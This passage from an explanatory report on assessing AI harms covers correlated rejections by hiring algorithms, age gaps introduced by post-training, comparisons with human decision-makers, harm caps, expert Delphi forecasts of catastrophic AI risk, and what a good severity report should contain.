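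The pymetrics data contain a milder version. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. If four screeners had each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% of applicants would have been rejected by all four. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found more repeated rejections than chance would produce. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies.

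They then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But under realistic assumptions about where people apply, an applicant would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. At five applications a week, the extra 15 would add three weeks of searching just to reach a human recruiter.

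Switching to a different supplier may not help much, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, whereas independent choices would have left out only 0.3%. However, all 20 employers were filling the same job, so some of the people left out were unsuited to it.

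Some of the overlap comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. The rate after post-training averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

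Most of that rise is not obviously an error, because post-training made the models better at matching candidates' skills to the job, and models that all correctly rate a candidate as weak will all reject her. The gap between age groups is harder to justify, because the researchers varied age independently of skills. They tested small open models on simplified profiles, so the exact percentages may not apply to the software that employers use.

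### Whether monoculture adds to the harm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that shared algorithms don't put more people out of work. Raghavan helped start this line of research with a 2021 paper on how shared algorithms can make hiring worse. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though using different algorithms changes who those ten are. Even a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can miss out if each ranks a different person first. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in ninety.

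Hedden and Raghavan are right about the total, and an assessor who counted every excluded applicant as an extra unemployed person would overstate the harm. But their example covers only one round of hiring. If all 90 jobs came up again each year, one unchanging algorithm would leave out the same ten people every time. If the rankings were instead random and independent each year, each person would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of missing out three years in a row. Since long unemployment makes the next job harder to get, three years without work for one person is probably worse than one year each for three people. Hedden and Raghavan could reply that employers update their algorithms, which would break up the pattern, but nobody has shown how often the updates change who gets rejected.

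Studies of overall welfare are also fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to total welfare in its model of hiring. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the applicants it favoured could choose among several offers. Neither result is much evidence of how people fare when every employer rejects them.

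An assessment should therefore treat monoculture as concentrating harm on fewer people, not as increasing the total. To measure this concentration, a regulator would need the supplier's records for all its customers, because no single employer can see which others rejected an applicant. Engineers may eventually be able to reduce the overlap in models' errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how far training can do this for accurate models.

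### Benefits and the human alternative

High stakes don't by themselves make a system a bad idea. That depends on what would happen without it:

net harm = expected harm with the system − expected harm under the alternative

The 200 million taxi trips cover a billion miles if each is five miles long. At the average American rate, human drivers would kill about 12 people over that distance, so the taxis, with six deaths, would save six lives a year. If human recruiters wrongly rejected 6% of applicants instead of 4%, 540 people would miss out on a job instead of 360. The deployment with the highest stakes may therefore also have the strongest case for staying in use.

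The stakes still matter because they determine how much harm could result from a wrong estimate. If the taxis' true rate of dangerous mistakes were three times the estimate, they would kill 18 people a year, six more than human drivers. A regulator with money for only one thorough investigation should probably spend it on the taxis.

The same comparison applies to benefits, such as the offenders face search helps to catch. It also matters who gains. The six people the taxis kill are mostly different from the people they save, so an assessor should report the deaths caused and the deaths prevented, as well as the difference.

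Convenience is the hardest benefit to weigh against deaths. If passengers valued each driverless trip at 50 cents more than an ordinary taxi ride, the total gain would be $100 million, more than the $85 million assigned to the deaths. Voorhoeve's test excludes trivial claims before adding up the rest, so a 50-cent gain would not count against a life.

### Harms treated as limits

Courts sometimes forbid a harm regardless of its benefits, whereas weighing expected harm against benefit would permit any harm if the benefit were large enough. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead and ruled that the US constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech reports. That rule would apply no matter how many frauds such arrests solved. The ruling does not settle whether the detective is liable.

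There are good reasons to treat some harms as limits. An innocent person in jail gets little of the benefit, never agreed to the risk, and cannot get the lost days back. If a city only had to pay for wrongful arrests, a rich one could let them continue. A limit also gives some protection against optimistic estimates by a deployer who wants the project to go ahead.

A limit can't require zero harm, though. A police force that guaranteed no wrongful arrests would have to stop arresting people. Workable limits either rule out a type of conduct, such as arresting someone on a match alone, or cap the risk, as aviation does with its target for catastrophic failures. Below the cap, regulators can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

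Choosing the cap involves the same trade between lives and money that the limit was supposed to avoid, but a regulator can make that trade once, in public, before any particular company's profits depend on the choice.

### Forecasting harms with no track record

The formula is little use for a harm that has never happened, because nobody has an error rate to put into it. The alternative is to ask experts. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals, in the same Delphi study that produced the five-level severity scale with the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe. The 24 risks condense 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

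The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over the five severity levels, according to how likely each level seemed by 2030. An expert could therefore indicate that a risk would probably do moderate damage but might end in disaster. Each expert rated each risk twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as before and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

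The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw how the others had answered and why, without names, and could revise their own answers. About 79% of them completed all three rounds.

If nothing changes, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%:

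- dangerous capabilities, at 12%
- weapons and cyberattacks, at 12%
- environmental harm, at 12%
- inequality and unemployment, at 11%
- concentration of power, at 11%

None of the 24 fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

### What the forecasts are worth

The 11% average for unemployment and inequality depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. One expert in the study pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. That would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing overall. By that standard, 11% might be too low. An expert picturing something as bad as a million deaths would have had a very different event in mind, and the average combines both interpretations.

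The margin above 10% also means little, because at most 66 experts judged this risk. For the five risks that the panel rated most severe, the 95% ranges without mitigations are 9 to 13 percentage points wide, so a result of 11% can't be distinguished from one of 9%. The experts also didn't all picture the same mitigations, because the survey left them undefined.

The panel may lean towards pessimism. Some experts volunteered for it, and earlier research found that specialists give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but an error of that size could turn 11% into about 1%. The answers are also a year old, a long time in this field.

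Such figures shouldn't go into the expected-harm formula. An 11% chance of losing at least $100 billion is an expected loss of at least $11 billion, about 130 times the cost of the taxi deaths in the example, so one uncertain estimate would determine the result of every comparison. The experts' written reasons and the rough ordering of the risks are more useful, because a regulator can use them to decide what to monitor and which warning signs to look for.

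For a single system, Wisakanto and colleagues offer a more practical method. The assessor breaks a possible disaster into steps, from something the system can do to the harm it might cause. The assessor then estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The result may still be wrong, but critics can identify which step they disagree with.

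### What a severity report should contain

A good severity report lets readers check the estimate and shows them what would change it. For the invented face search, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| People affected | About ten wrongful arrests a year from 50,000 searches, plus the families of those arrested |
| Harm in natural units | 300 days in jail, with lost jobs, homes and contact with children listed separately |
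| Range | Two to 50 arrests, because detectives may miss anywhere from 0.2% to 5% of false leads |
| Weights | One month in jail counts as one aggravated assault, from a survey, and only for comparison with crimes prevented |
| People consulted | People whom police have wrongly arrested, defence lawyers, and groups whom the software misidentifies most often |
| Repair | The city can repay wages and clear records, but nobody can return the days |
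| Stopping level | One arrest without independent evidence suspends all searches, and 20 wrongful arrests in a year end the programme |

Most of these entries are easy to fill in badly. The number of searches has to appear next to the number of arrests. The range should come from the least certain input, which here is the share of errors that detectives miss. If the force consulted people and then ignored their advice, the report should include that fact and the reason.

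The stopping level deserves the most thought. The deployer should set it before launch, because after a year of use there will be contracts, staff and reputations to protect. The deployer should also name a person with the power to switch the system off, and make sure reports of harm reach that person. A threshold of 20 wrongful arrests, for example, works only if someone detects and reports each one.

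### Signs of a bad report

Some faults are visible without any technical knowledge:

- The report gives a single score, and readers can't recover the number of people hurt or what happened to them.
- A count has no denominator, like the "over a dozen" wrongful arrests that CBS News reported.
- An error rate appears without the number of uses. "99.9% accurate" could mean one mistake a year or a million.
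- The figures pool groups, sites or jobs that ought to appear separately.
- A zero stands where nobody looked.
- The benefits are totals, while the harms are only the excess over what people would have done.
- No result, however bad, would lead anyone to stop using the system.
- The vendor paid the assessor, chose the data or could block publication.

A finding can be true even if a vendor paid for it. Researchers at pymetrics had published an analysis that found no racial gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny, and the independent team got a similar result when it pooled the data in the same way. The team found gaps only because it went on to examine each position. Its agreement with pymetrics also gave the company no right to edit or veto the results. Readers of any paid assessment therefore need to know who chose the comparison, and what would have happened to the report if its findings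 had embarrassed the vendor.
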